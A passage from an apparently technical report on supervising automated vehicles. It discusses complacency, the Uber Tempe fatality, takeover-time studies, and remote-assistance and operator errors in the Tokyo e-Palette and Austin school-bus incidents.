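|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2% | 98 | 2 |
| 20 | 25% | 15 | 5 |
| 5 | 50% | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 80% | 0.1 | 0.4 |

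Between the first two rows, the software becomes five times more reliable, but the number of missed failures more than doubles because the chance of missing each failure rises by a factor of 12.5. That chance can't exceed 100%, so any improvement of more than fourfold from the second row must reduce the number of missed failures, even if the supervisor falls asleep.

The argument implies that a company should not relax supervision just because its software has improved. Koopman thinks supervision should become stricter as a vehicle moves from the second stage to the third. The argument doesn't imply that the vehicle would be safer without a supervisor, since the supervisor still handles some failures in every row.

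For slow vehicles, the calculation must also include the harm that each missed failure causes. If every missed failure led to an unbraked collision with an adult pedestrian, the five missed failures in the second row would cause about 0.6 serious injuries per 1,000 hours at 25 km/h and 2.8 at 50 km/h, according to the American injury formula. Lower speed makes the dangerous middle stage less harmful but doesn't remove it. Counting every response as a success or a miss also leaves out responses that reduce the harm without preventing it.

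### Testing the curve

Koopman drew two hypothetical curves, one for a vehicle that is easier to supervise and one for a vehicle that is harder. Only the second had a period in which the test vehicle was less safe than a car with a human driver.

Laboratory studies of automated systems have found that people detect failures less reliably when failures are rare. But rarer failures increase total risk only if the chance of missing one grows by a larger factor than the failure rate falls. No published study appears to have measured whether this happens with automated vehicles.

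In the 60-driver experiment, participants in the faster condition met twice as many hazards per minute but detected a smaller share of them, the opposite of what Koopman's curve would suggest. This isn't a fair test of the curve, because they also had twice as many harmless cars to check. Still, it suggests that frequent failures do not keep a supervisor alert if spotting them takes a lot of effort.

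Developers' own records could provide a better test. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (2020) reports that the company had driven more than 20 million miles on public roads since 2009, most of them with a trained operator in the driver's seat. To test the curve, a developer would also need to count the dangerous failures in each version of its software and work out how many the operators missed.

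### The Tempe fatality

The best-documented case of an inattentive supervisor is the crash that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, on 18 March 2018. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) draws on data from the Uber test car and video from a camera facing the operator. The car was travelling at about 44 mph (71 km/h), much faster than slow automated vehicles travel, and had been driving itself for 19 minutes.

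The operator's phone was streaming a television show throughout the trip. While the car was moving, she spent 34% of the time looking down towards the bottom of the centre console, where she had put the phone. On an earlier lap, she had looked down continuously for 26.5 seconds on the same stretch of road. In the last three minutes, she looked down 23 times.

| Time before impact | Automated driving system | Operator |
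|---|---|---|
| 6 s | Has not detected the pedestrian | Looks down |
| 5.6 s | Detects the pedestrian but classifies her as a vehicle | Still looking down |
| 2.6 s | Classifies her as a bicycle and predicts no conflict | Still looking down |
| 1.2 s | Identifies an emergency and holds back braking for one second | Still looking down |
| 1 s | Still holding back | Looks up at about this time |
| 0.2 s | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
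| 0.02 s | Disengages as the operator takes over | Begins to steer left |

The car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph (63 km/h), and the operator braked 0.7 seconds later. The software never correctly predicted the pedestrian's path because it kept reclassifying her and discarded its record of her movement each time. It also did not account for people crossing away from a crosswalk.

NTSB investigators calculated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and start responding in time to prevent the collision. Griffiths and Van Staveren's reconstruction led to the same conclusion.

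Uber had designed the one-second pause to avoid violent braking for false alarms, and the operator received no alert when it began. After the pause, the software would brake hard only if this could prevent the collision completely. Otherwise, it left the operator to reduce the severity of the crash. If the brakes had slowed the car at the software's limit of 7 m/s² from the moment it identified the emergency, the impact speed would have been about 28 km/h instead of 63. Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, so the actual software would have slowed the car much less.

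The car had Volvo's collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but these switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Uber and Volvo were concerned that the radars would interfere with each other and that the brakes might receive conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of the pedestrian's movement, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. Its emergency braking slowed the car enough for the pedestrian to get clear in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to less than 10 mph (16 km/h) in the other three.

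### What Uber knew about its operators

The operator had completed the test route 73 times in automated mode, and the company's fleet had driven it about 50,000 times. She had received an award for her overall performance a few months before the collision. About 19 minutes before impact, the system warned her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. She could respond promptly to a warning, but because the system failed to predict the pedestrian's path, it did not warn her until 0.2 seconds before impact.

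The NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency. It fits better with trust built up over many uneventful trips than with vigilance fading over 19 minutes, since the show was already streaming when the car left the depot. The investigators found no evidence that she was tired.

The National Transportation Safety Board concluded that Uber's 2018 crash in Tempe, Arizona, happened because the operator failed to monitor the road and the automated driving system. It also found that Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency contributed to the crash. Managers rarely reviewed video from the inward-facing cameras, usually only after someone had reported a possible violation. Even so, Uber had identified 18 operators who broke its phone policy between April 2017 and February 2018. It retrained nine and dismissed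 nine. Random checks of the video would probably have found more violations.

About five months before the crash, Uber had also stopped putting a second person in each car. A new tablet made it easier to record events, and using one operator per car let the company run more cars. Uber reduced supervision while its software was still making dangerous mistakes, which is close to what Koopman warns against. Koopman argues in *The Lesson Learned from the Tempe Arizona Autonomous Driving System Testing Fatality* that people should be expected to become complacent when they supervise a system that works most of the time. Firing an operator would therefore not solve the problem, because the next operator would be in the same position.

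Most of this applies to slow vehicles too, since a shuttle attendant can also look at a phone and a company can also leave video unreviewed. But the harm from a lapse depends on speed. Suppose a supervisor looks away for five seconds, and at a random moment in that time a failure becomes visible, with a person 12 metres ahead. Even if the brakes act the instant the supervisor looks back, at 25 km/h they prevent only 17% of the collisions and make another 17% less severe. At 10 km/h they prevent 79% and make 7% less severe. A real supervisor would do worse at both speeds, because reacting takes time. Very low speed can therefore make up for some inattention if the danger is visible from far enough away.

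### Two-person crews

After the crash, Uber put a second person back in its test cars. One watched the road and was ready to take over, while the other recorded events and acted as a backup observer. The NTSB considered this an improvement, but it based that view on its investigation of one crash, not on a comparison of one- and two-person crews.

If two supervisors each missed 30% of failures independently, together they would miss 9%. Real crews are unlikely to do that well, because both people become less attentive when nothing happens for hours, and each may rely on the other to watch. The second person also has to warn the first, which takes time. But having a colleague in the next seat makes it harder for a supervisor to watch television for 39 minutes, even if the colleague doesn't spot the pedestrian.

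### Gaze monitoring and other checks

Uber's new cameras sounded a chime when the operator looked away from the road for several seconds. They also sent a report to a supervisor, who reviewed the video. In the three minutes before the Tempe collision, seven of the operator's glances lasted at least three seconds, so a system set to chime at three seconds would have given several warnings before the last glance. This measure deals more directly with what went wrong in Tempe than the others here, but the investigators had no data on how much it reduces missed failures.

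A camera can detect where someone is looking but not whether they understand what they see. Camera monitoring also suits a driver's seat better than a shuttle cabin, where an attendant should look to the sides and behind. A shuttle operator could monitor attendants' phone use instead. Software could check whether remote staff are looking at the screen that shows a moving vehicle.

Checks that require only a simple action are weaker. Train drivers have long had to hold down a pedal or press a button at intervals to show that they are awake. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (2026) cites evidence that drivers learn to do this automatically, even when they are no longer properly aware of what is happening. Similarly, test-track research in Pipkorn's *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (2022) found that requiring drivers to keep their hands on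 the wheel did not prevent late responses or crashes when a hazard appeared without a warning. Uber had told its operators to keep their hands hovering over the wheel and a foot over the brake, but nobody checked whether they did.

### Shorter shifts

Uber also cut time in the driver's seat to four hours per shift, with a compulsory break after two. AVSC similarly suggests a break after every two hours. These limits make sense as protection against fatigue. *Waymo's Fatigue Risk Management Framework* (Favaro, Hutchings and colleagues) treats fatigue as a risk to prevent before a shift and monitor during it.

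These limits do much less to prevent a loss of vigilance, because most of the decline comes in the first 15 minutes. The Tempe operator had been driving for only about 45 minutes, so neither limit would have applied. Swapping roles every 15 or 20 minutes would match the laboratory findings better. A two-person crew or a control room could do this, but a lone attendant couldn't. The 40-minute simulator drives ran without a break, so it is also uncertain how far a short change of task would restore attention.

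### Staged failures

An operator could also stage failures so that supervisors expect them. In Koopman's terms, this would make failures seem more frequent without making the vehicle less reliable. *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control over Partially Automated Driving* (2026) did something similar in a simulator, where every automated drive included a silent failure that would lead to a collision with a motorcycle unless the driver intervened. The motorcycle's position varied so that participants couldn't learn where to look. This design is useful for studying responses, but a failure on every drive gives participants a reason to stay alert that working supervisors don't have.

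One or two staged failures per shift probably wouldn't keep supervisors alert, since detection fell in the simulator even with a hazard every minute or so. They would be more useful for measuring how often supervisors miss failures. If supervisors missed 30 of 100, the operator could estimate the miss rate at 30%, give or take about nine percentage points. Repeating the test as the vehicle improved would provide the data that Koopman's curve lacks.

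AVSC advises against introducing faults on public roads, so operators would have to stage them on closed courses or in simulators, where supervisors know they are being tested. For remote staff, operators may be able to insert a fictional hazard into a video feed while the real vehicle is parked. Scoring of these tests should not penalise needless stops too heavily. Koopman warns that judging test programmes by how rarely humans intervene could encourage safety drivers to take chances when they are unsure.

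### Secondary tasks and better displays

Giving a supervisor something else to do may relieve boredom, but it can also take their eyes off the road. *Small Talk, Big Impact?* (2025) tested a conversational AI agent with people riding in an automated car on a test track. The riders had nothing to do for seven monotonous three-minute laps, and the drive ended with a request to take over. Because the car gave a warning, the experiment can't show whether conversation helps people notice a failure that comes without one. Chatting with an agent also conflicts with AVSC's advice to limit conversation to matters of safe operation.

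Tasks that direct attention to the road seem more promising. *Audiovisual messages may improve the processing of traffic information and driver attention* used recordings of brain activity and found some support for giving traffic messages to drivers of partially automated cars. A shuttle attendant could name each crossing or approaching cyclist aloud, which would require looking outside, but no one has tested whether this improves detection. Serving passengers or filling in an online form is a poor substitute because it keeps the attendant's attention inside the vehicle.

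Showing the supervisor what the vehicle is about to do can also help. *From Awareness to Intent* cites research in which projecting the planned path onto the windscreen improved drivers' responses to silent failures. If the path runs through a pedestrian, the supervisor can act before the vehicle fails to slow down. But the supervisor still has to be looking, and the hazards in these studies were relatively simple.

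Automatic emergency braking that works independently of the automated driving system can compensate for some of the supervisor's remaining lapses. After the Tempe crash, Uber kept Volvo's system on during automated driving and limited its tests to 25 mph (40 km/h). In a closed-course reconstruction at the original speed, with a dummy pushing a bicycle, the same model of Volvo either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. Unlike a supervisor's attention, such a system's performance doesn't decline after months without a failure, but it may miss some of the same pedestrians as the main system, especially if both depend on similar sensors.

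## How long a takeover takes and what people do first

A supervisor who is looking at the road when a failure begins still needs time to respond. In the worked example, with a person 12 metres ahead of a vehicle at 25 km/h, the brakes have to act within 0.86 seconds to prevent contact, and after 1.73 seconds braking makes no difference. Researchers have timed thousands of takeovers, but mostly in conditions that are easier for the supervisor than a silent failure.

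### From seeing to braking

The supervisor has to notice that something is happening, understand it, decide what to do, and move a hand or foot to a control. The brakes then take a moment to build up force. How long each stage takes depends on what the supervisor was doing beforehand. *Analysis of Disengagements in Semi-Autonomous Vehicles* (Favaro, Eurich and colleagues, 2019) lists an experiment in which people reading a magazine looked back at the road 1.3 to 1.4 seconds after a request to take over, but needed 5.7 to 7.8 seconds to get their hands on the wheel. There was no traffic, so they had little reason to hurry. Even so, according to research cited in *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019), moving the arms can take longer than noticing and understanding the request. An attendant with a thumb already on a stop button skips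 most of that movement, so their response time goes mainly to understanding the situation and deciding what to do.

Experimenters usually measure takeover time up to the moment the driver has turned the wheel by about two degrees or pressed the brake pedal a tenth of the way down. The danger may keep growing after this first input. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, examined 6,206 takeovers on real roads by people supervising Level 2 systems. In 2,031 of them, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5% of these cases, the time to collision (the gap divided by the closing speed) reached a lower minimum in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before.

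When drivers braked, the average time to collision kept falling for about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. Some of that delay comes from the car, but much of it probably comes from drivers pressing the pedal gradually. Wang and Zhou allow 0.3 seconds for the vehicle's response in their model of these takeovers.

### With and without a warning

A warning tells the supervisor when to act. If they were looking elsewhere, it also brings their eyes back to the road.

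When a vehicle fails silently, a supervisor who is watching can have difficulty recognising the failure. An attendant may see a pedestrian clearly and have no reason to intervene, because the vehicle normally brakes for pedestrians. Suppose it usually starts braking 12 metres away. Until it passes that point, it is behaving as it should. After that, the attendant has 0.86 seconds to realise that it isn't slowing, decide that it won't, and get the brakes working. Intervening earlier would give the attendant more time but would also stop the vehicle for many pedestrians it had already detected.

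A distracted supervisor goes through the same steps, but only after looking up. We can't predict from reaction-time experiments how long the supervisor will take to look up, because that depends on how long the lapse lasts.

### Average times in warned trials

The largest meta-analysis is still the one by Zhang and colleagues, who combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants. The studies reported 520 average takeover times, one for each experimental condition, and the mean of these averages was 2.72 seconds. The standard deviation of 1.45 seconds measures variation between conditions, not between individual people. The averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with the longest coming from an experiment that gave drivers a 60-second countdown.

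Drivers take over more slowly when they have more time. Takeover times averaged 2.25 seconds in conditions with an immediate risk of collision, and 3.95 seconds in conditions with no foreseeable collision or at least 15 seconds to spare. A long takeover time in an experiment without urgency is therefore weak evidence of how fast the same person could have acted.

Zhang and colleagues also collected studies that compared two conditions directly, which gives a better idea of what speeds people up or slows them down.

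| Condition | Change in average takeover time |
|---|---|
| Holding a device such as a phone | 1.33 s slower |
| Eyes closed beforehand (five or fewer studies) | 1.19 s slower |
| No request to take over | 0.58 s slower |
| Visual task with hands free | 0.29 s slower |
| Able to anticipate the request (five or fewer studies) | 0.54 s faster |
| Second takeover instead of the first | 1.00 s faster |

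The effect of the phone is a practical reason to keep attendants' hands empty. An online form on a tablet could delay a takeover as much as a private message.

Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, reviewed 100 articles without pooling the times again. They concluded that no single takeover time fits every driver and situation, and propose that vehicles predict how long a particular driver will need and add a margin. That could work well for a failure the vehicle detects early, but it can't help with a silent one.

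Their review also includes much faster times from test drivers. Liang and colleagues calculated an average of 1.14 seconds from 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, whose own averages ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. Test drivers are trained and supposed to be watching, so they resemble a good shuttle attendant more than students in a simulator do. But the manufacturers may not all have measured the same thing. California's reporting rule, for example, required the time from the alert to manual control but, as Favaro and colleagues point out, did not specify whether steering, accelerating or braking counted as manual control. A silent failure triggers no alert, so it has no takeover time to report under such a rule.

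### Why these averages do not fit silent failures

When researchers changed only whether there was a warning, people responded more slowly without one. The overall averages in the meta-analysis show the opposite, with responses taking 2.40 seconds in the 34 conditions with no request to take over and 2.75 seconds in the 486 with one. But the experiments without a request mostly involved Level 2 systems, whose drivers have to watch the road anyway.

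Even the 0.58-second penalty is probably too small for a working supervisor. Most participants in these experiments know that they will have to take over, often several times in an hour. An attendant may be facing a dangerous failure for the first time after months of uneventful trips, and first takeovers are about a second slower than second ones. Zhang and colleagues also warn that the published means are too low because they leave out participants who do nothing before the simulated crash and so have no takeover time.

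*From Awareness to Intent* gives more direct evidence on silent failures. Each of its 48 drivers sat in a simulator while an automated car drove them round a town and failed six times without warning. Some hazards were in plain view, such as a parked car that pulled out, and others were hidden at first, such as a pedestrian behind an advertising board. The hazard, or a clue to it, was visible for 8 to 15 seconds.

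Drivers did nothing in about 15% of the failures analysed. When drivers did take over, an average of 1.1 seconds remained before the collision, with a standard deviation of almost a second. The margin was about 1.1 seconds shorter for hidden hazards than for visible ones, and 0.6 seconds shorter at night than by day.

These drivers had an advantage over a real supervisor, because they had practised a silent failure beforehand and soon learned to expect more. The simulator paused as soon as they braked or steered, so a "successful" takeover means only that they acted before the collision. Some of them would presumably have crashed anyway. On the other hand, many had a good view of the hazard for several seconds and may have been waiting to see what the car would do.

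### The slow responses

A few takeovers take much longer than the rest, and these slow ones cause most of the harm. *'Takeover time' in driverless cars crucial to safety* (University of Southampton, 2017) describes a simulator experiment in which 26 drivers travelling at 70 mph (113 km/h) took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to take over. Nothing dangerous was happening, so the slowest drivers might have been able to respond sooner. The researchers, Eriksson and Stanton, recommended designing for the whole range of takeover times instead of the average.

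Many researchers publish only the mean and standard deviation of takeover times. If the times follow a log-normal distribution, which has a long tail of slow times, these two figures are enough to estimate roughly how long the slowest people take. The table gives this estimate for three experiments listed by Liang and colleagues, and for one cited by Zhang and colleagues in which people had to brake when they saw a conspicuous red stop sign.

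| Situation | Mean (standard deviation) | Slowest 5% take at least | Slowest 1% take at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braking for a red stop sign | 0.87 s (0.24 s) | 1.3 s | 1.6 s |
| Watching a video, warned by sound and a visual signal | 1.97 s (0.95 s) | 3.8 s | 5.1 s |
| No other task, light traffic, warned by sound | 2.58 s (0.97 s) | 4.4 s | 5.6 s |
| Reading, warned by sound and a visual signal | 3.61 s (1.79 s) | 7.0 s | 9.6 s |

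In a fleet with 100 emergencies a year, supervisors who responded like the people who were reading would take seven seconds or more to respond in about five of them. The values in the 1% column depend heavily on the assumed curve, and a curve fitted to alert volunteers doesn't account for a supervisor who has fallen asleep.

The people watching a video took over faster than those with nothing else to do. But the two groups were in separate experiments with different roads and warnings, and such differences can easily outweigh the effect of a distraction. An operator who wants to know how quickly its own attendants take over will have to time them in its own vehicle.

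### The San José experiment

A quick response matters less if it is the wrong one. In a Mineta Transportation Institute study at San José State University, Favaro and colleagues observed drivers accelerating when their automated car failed. They recruited 40 people, four of whom dropped out with motion sickness. The other 36 were evenly split between men and women and between three age groups.

Each participant drove a simulated motorway manually for about five minutes and then let the car drive itself for up to half an hour. They knew the car might hand back control, and they had been told to watch the road and stay in their lane. The automation switched off once, just before a bend, at either 55 or 65 mph (89 or 105 km/h). A recorded voice repeated "Danger! Take back control" and an icon lit up on the central console. Half the participants said afterwards that they had not seen the icon.

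All 36 participants steered first, most commonly after about 1.3 seconds. They most commonly pressed the accelerator at 4.3 seconds and the brake at 5.1 seconds. Twenty-eight accelerated before they braked, and about nine of those wrongly remembered braking first. One participant reached almost 90 mph.

The simulated road had no obstacle, and the instruction to stay in lane made steering the obvious response, so the result doesn't mean that three quarters of shuttle attendants would accelerate towards a pedestrian. The car also began to slow when the automation released the accelerator, so pressing the pedal gently would have been reasonable. Favaro and colleagues considered this explanation but did not think it accounted for how much some people accelerated, or for the false memories. The false memories also matter to investigators, because a supervisor may sincerely report braking when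 the vehicle's log shows that they didn't.

Participants also overestimated how well they had done. All but one described their takeover as successful, but the car left its lane in 69% of takeovers. The car's maximum distance from the centre of the lane averaged 1.45 metres, compared with 0.60 metres when the same people had driven manually.

Speed made the biggest difference. The average maximum drift was 0.91 metres at 55 mph and 1.99 metres at 65 mph. Eight people, all in the slower group, controlled the car better after the failure than in their manual practice. Favaro and colleagues argue that regulators should consider a maximum speed for automated driving wherever a human is the backup, perhaps below the limit for ordinary cars. They found no case for an age limit, since drivers over 55 did at least as well as the others.

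Geometry explains some of the speed effect. If a car goes straight where the road bends, the distance it drifts in a given time rises with the square of its speed, so going from 55 to 65 mph should add about 40% to the drift for the same response time. The observed drift more than doubled, which suggests that people also steered less well at the higher speed. With only 18 people at each speed, though, some of the difference could be chance.

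The experiment supports lower speeds in general, but 55 mph is more than three times a shuttle's speed, and shuttle routes have tighter bends. A shuttle that fails at 25 km/h on a bend with a 20-metre radius would drift about two metres in 1.3 seconds. So a low speed limit helps only if the vehicle also slows for corners.

### Remote supervisors

A remote supervisor who is called to a vehicle starts without knowing what is around it. According to experts interviewed for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles (2025)*, the operator in remote driving usually receives a notification, checks and confirms it, connects to the vehicle, assesses the situation, and only then takes over, once the vehicle has reached a safe state. Someone in the driver's seat can skip the first few of these steps.

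Assessing the situation could take up most of the takeover time. *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge responding to transition demands*, a review published by the British government, reports that people in the vehicle need 3 to 20 seconds to regain awareness. Remote staff see and feel less, so there is little reason to expect them to be faster. Published takeover times for remote drivers of moving vehicles are scarce, perhaps because few researchers think such takeovers are sensible. *Introducing ROADS* cites an argument that making a remote operator take over a fast vehicle within seconds would be unsafe, which would limit remote takeovers to vehicles that have stopped or are moving at less than 10 mph (16 km/h).

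Even 10 mph is too fast for a sudden hazard, because a vehicle at that speed travels 13 metres in three seconds. The 10 mph limit makes more sense as a condition for starting remote driving than as a way to avoid collisions.

*Introducing ROADS* reports an experiment on remote assistance that isn't urgent. Its 23 participants guided simulated vehicles through road works by choosing a suggested path, placing points or drawing a route with the mouse. They had 120 seconds to handle one to four vehicles at once. They could manage several, but they performed worse as the number rose, and they resolved the fewest requests when they had to draw the route. The simulation left out network delay.

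These times do not apply to a remote supervisor who is already watching the right vehicle and only has to order a stop. That person's response time should be closer to an on-board attendant's, plus the network delay, but no published experiment appears to have measured it.

### A stop command or full control

To issue a stop command, the supervisor makes one decision, and the software then brakes. To take full control, the supervisor also has to decide whether to brake or steer, judge how much, and then keep the vehicle on the road. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving (2025)* similarly distinguishes immediate responses, such as looking up or pressing the switch that changes driving mode, from slower, more deliberate control of the vehicle. People who were more aware of the situation made the immediate responses sooner, but their awareness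 explained little more about when they began deliberate control.

There seem to be no published timings of shuttle attendants pressing stop buttons. The nearest available figure is the 0.87 seconds that people took to brake for the red stop sign. They knew in advance what the sign meant and what to do. An attendant wondering whether the vehicle has noticed a pedestrian has no such clear signal, so 0.87 seconds is closer to a best case than a typical time.

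Regaining full control takes much longer. Favaro and colleagues list an experiment in which drivers needed two to five seconds' notice to get past a closed lane. Bloomfield, Fletcher and Khlaaf, in *Considering human/machine interactions*, cite research suggesting that 8 to 10 seconds is enough for a comfortable takeover. A vehicle at 25 km/h covers 56 to 69 metres in that time, which is longer than many stretches between shuttle stops and junctions.

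A stop command is also more consistent, because a supervisor cannot press it in the wrong direction and the vehicle can brake as hard as its designers allow. Drivers with a pedal often brake more gently. In takeovers that Wang and Zhou classed as rapid closing on a vehicle ahead, the median peak braking over the following three seconds was 3.3 m/s². Some of these drivers may not have needed to brake harder, but braking at that rate in the worked example would cut the supervisor's deadline for preventing contact from 0.86 to 0.68 seconds.

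The advantage disappears when stopping is the wrong response, as it was in front of the reversing truck in Las Vegas. For most hazards in front of a slow vehicle, though, it makes sense to stop first and take manual control afterwards, when there is time to look around. A system that makes the supervisor switch to manual mode before braking reverses this order.

### The worked example with measured times

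If the brakes take effect 0.3 seconds after the supervisor acts, the supervisor in the worked example must act within 0.56 seconds to prevent contact. Acting after 1.43 seconds makes no difference to the impact speed. The table below uses the same log-normal curves and assumes that everyone brakes at 4 m/s². The last column shows the results if the vehicle is travelling at 10 km/h instead, with the person still 12 metres ahead.

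| Supervisor responds like someone who is | Prevents contact at 25 km/h | Reduces impact speed at 25 km/h | Too late at 25 km/h | Prevents contact at 10 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Braking for a red stop sign | 7% | 91% | 2% | Nearly 100% |
| Watching a video, then warned | 1% | 31% | 68% | 94% |
| Free of other tasks, then warned | 0% | 7% | 93% | 88% |
| Reading, then warned | 0% | 4% | 96% | 61% |

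At 25 km/h, even the fastest group rarely prevents the collision, but nearly always makes it less severe. An average response of 0.87 seconds reduces the impact speed to about 15 km/h, which lowers the chance of serious injury from about 11% to about 5% by the American injury formula. A test driver who takes 1.14 seconds reduces the impact speed only to 20 km/h. If the lack of a warning adds another 0.58 seconds, the test driver responds too late to reduce the impact speed at all.

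Over a link with a half-second round-trip delay, a remote supervisor who takes three seconds to understand the scene could keep a vehicle travelling at 25 km/h from hitting a person only if that person were at least 32 metres ahead. A supervisor who takes 20 seconds would need 150 metres. At 10 km/h, 12 metres would be just enough for the supervisor who takes three seconds.

The warned drivers in the table might take over faster in a shuttle, because people hurry when they can see that time is short. However, a supervisor gets no warning of a silent failure. We can check the result against the drivers in *From Awareness to Intent*, if we assume that supervisors of slow vehicles would act with the same time left before impact. When the hazard was in plain view, the drivers acted with roughly 1.6 seconds left, enough for a vehicle at 25 km/h to stop. When it was hidden at first, they had about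 0.6 seconds left, in which the same vehicle would slow only to 21 km/h. In about one failure in seven, the driver did nothing and the vehicle would have hit the person at full speed.

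## When the supervisor's intervention causes or worsens the harm

A supervisor who responds too late usually does not change how severe a collision is. Some interventions make the harm worse by moving a vehicle that had stopped safely or stopping one that would have been safer moving. There are four main kinds of harmful intervention, and each calls for different limits on the supervisor or the vehicle.

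| Harmful intervention | How it does harm | Design limits that help |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong permission to proceed | A vehicle that has stopped for someone sets off again | A second check before the restart, and a low speed just after it |
| Poor manual or remote driving | The supervisor steers or accelerates into something | A low speed cap, with obstacle braking left on |
| Needless or violent stop | Passengers fall, or a driver behind runs into the vehicle | Seat belts, and a gentle stop command alongside the emergency one |
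| Stop in a dangerous place | The vehicle blocks an ambulance, or hides a pedestrian from overtaking drivers | A slow way to move it again, and signals that other drivers understand |

The best-documented cases in which supervisors wrongly gave permission or drove poorly by remote control involve clear human mistakes. Most of the recorded harm from stopping, however, began when the vehicle stopped automatically. These cases are still relevant because a supervisor's stop command uses the same brakes and can leave the vehicle in the same place.

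### The e-Palette collision in Tokyo

On 26 August 2021, an automated shuttle hit a visually impaired athlete in the athletes' village of the Tokyo Paralympics. The shuttle, an electric Toyota e-Palette, had an operator on board.

Toyota (2021) announced the next day that the vehicle had collided at about 2 p.m. with a pedestrian who was "about to cross" at a pedestrian crossing. The company apologised and suspended the service but gave no cause. In a second statement on 30 August, Toyota (2021) said that the e-Palette was turning right at a junction without traffic signals when it detected a person in the junction and stopped. The operator judged it safe to continue and started the vehicle again, then checked the surroundings and began to slow down manually. The sensors detected a pedestrian coming towards the junction and triggered the automatic brakes. The operator also applied the emergency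 brakes, but the vehicle hit the pedestrian before it had fully stopped.

The two statements are compatible. The first gives the pedestrian's location, and the second adds what the vehicle and the operator did. But neither makes clear whether the person the vehicle first stopped for was the athlete it later hit. The second statement mentions a person in the junction and then a pedestrian coming towards it, which suggests two people. If so, the operator may have been right that the first person was clear but missed the second. If it was the athlete both times, the operator overrode a stop that was protecting him.

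Either way, the vehicle was stationary until the operator restarted it. The operator then helped limit the harm, since both sets of brakes came on before contact. Toyota's statements give no speeds or distances, so we can't calculate how much the braking reduced the impact speed.

The BBC's *Tokyo 2020* identified the athlete as Aramitsu Kitazono, a member of Japan's judo team. He had only cuts and bruises, but he had to withdraw from his event.

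Toyota blamed the way the junction was managed as well as the operator. Only two guides were directing people there, too few to check everyone's movements, and they had no adequate way to coordinate with the operators. The company raised the number of guides at junctions from six to more than 20 and assigned separate guides to vehicles and pedestrians. It also made the vehicles' warning sounds louder, which would especially help people who cannot see a vehicle coming.

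Toyota put a second safety staff member on board each vehicle and gave operators manual control over accelerating, slowing and stopping. Manual control made it clearer who was responsible for the speed, but it relied more on the kind of judgement that had just failed. The extra staff may have compensated for that. Service resumed on 31 August with all the changes in place, so nobody can tell which of them helped.

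### Checking before a restart

The e-Palette's sensors detected the pedestrian only after the vehicle had set off again. A check before the restart would have been more likely to prevent the collision if it covered people approaching the road as well as those already in it.

Suppose a shuttle five metres long stands five metres short of a crossing. If it accelerates at 1 m/s², its rear end takes 4.5 seconds to get past the crossing. Someone walking at 1.3 m/s covers 5.8 metres in that time. A supervisor who checks only the lane ahead would therefore miss people who could reach the shuttle's path before it has passed.

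Limiting the speed after a restart gives the operator and the automatic brakes more time. If someone is three metres ahead and the vehicle accelerates at 1 m/s², the brakes have to act within 2.2 seconds of the vehicle setting off, assuming they slow it at 4 m/s². A cap of 3 km/h extends this to 3.9 seconds. But at 3 km/h the shuttle would need 12 seconds to clear the crossing, during which more people could walk into its path. It makes sense for the shuttle to creep forward until the operator can see both sides of the road, and then either stop or cross promptly.

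An operator could also be required to confirm separately that the original obstacle has gone and that nobody else is approaching. This would slow every restart slightly, and attendants who restart the shuttle many times a day may start confirming both without looking. A sensor check doesn't have that weakness, but it can miss the same people that the route-planning system missed.

### The school bus in Austin

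A remote supervisor can make the same kind of mistake. On the morning of 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car stopped for a school bus picking up pupils on a five-lane road in Austin, Texas. The bus had its red lights flashing and both stop arms extended, and Texas law required approaching drivers to stop and stay stopped.

The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account based on video. A Waymo car approaching the bus from the opposite direction was the first vehicle to stop. It sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and an agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No". The car then drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

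Five human drivers also passed the bus, four before the agent answered and one following the Waymo car. There was no collision. But the Waymo car had been stationary, in daylight and on a dry road, and it drove past a bus that children were boarding because the agent answered wrongly.

The NTSB has not yet determined why the agent answered incorrectly. Senator Edward J. Markey's office asked whether a slow connection had given the agent outdated images and whether the agent held an American driving licence. The agent was in Michigan, and the typical delay on Waymo's American links is too short to explain the mistake, although an unusually bad connection might explain it. Alternatively, the agent may have seen other cars passing and assumed the bus's signals were off.

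Robotaxi companies say their vehicles can reject bad advice. Zoox told Markey that its robotaxi would not act on guidance that "conflicts with reality or presents a safety risk". That protects against an agent who directs the vehicle into a wall its sensors have detected. It offers much less protection when the vehicle requests help because its software can't interpret the scene. In Austin, the software could not reliably determine whether the signals were active, so it had little basis for rejecting the agent's "No".

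If the agent wrongly says that the bus's signals are active, the car waits a little longer than it needs to, but if the agent wrongly says that they are off, the car may drive past a child who is about to cross. So a "No" should need stronger evidence than a "Yes". Waymo could ask a second agent to confirm it, but two people looking at the same unclear image might make the same mistake. Waiting for the bus to move off would provide independent evidence, but it would delay the car behind buses that have broken down.

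Some of Waymo's problems with school buses came from software rather than remote agents. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's own description of a software fault in 3,067 vehicles. A software release in August 2025 had changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. Some cars stopped for a school bus, then drove on because the software wrongly classified them as blocking it. Waymo linked 12 traffic citations but no collisions to the fault, and it had updated every affected vehicle by 17 November 2025.

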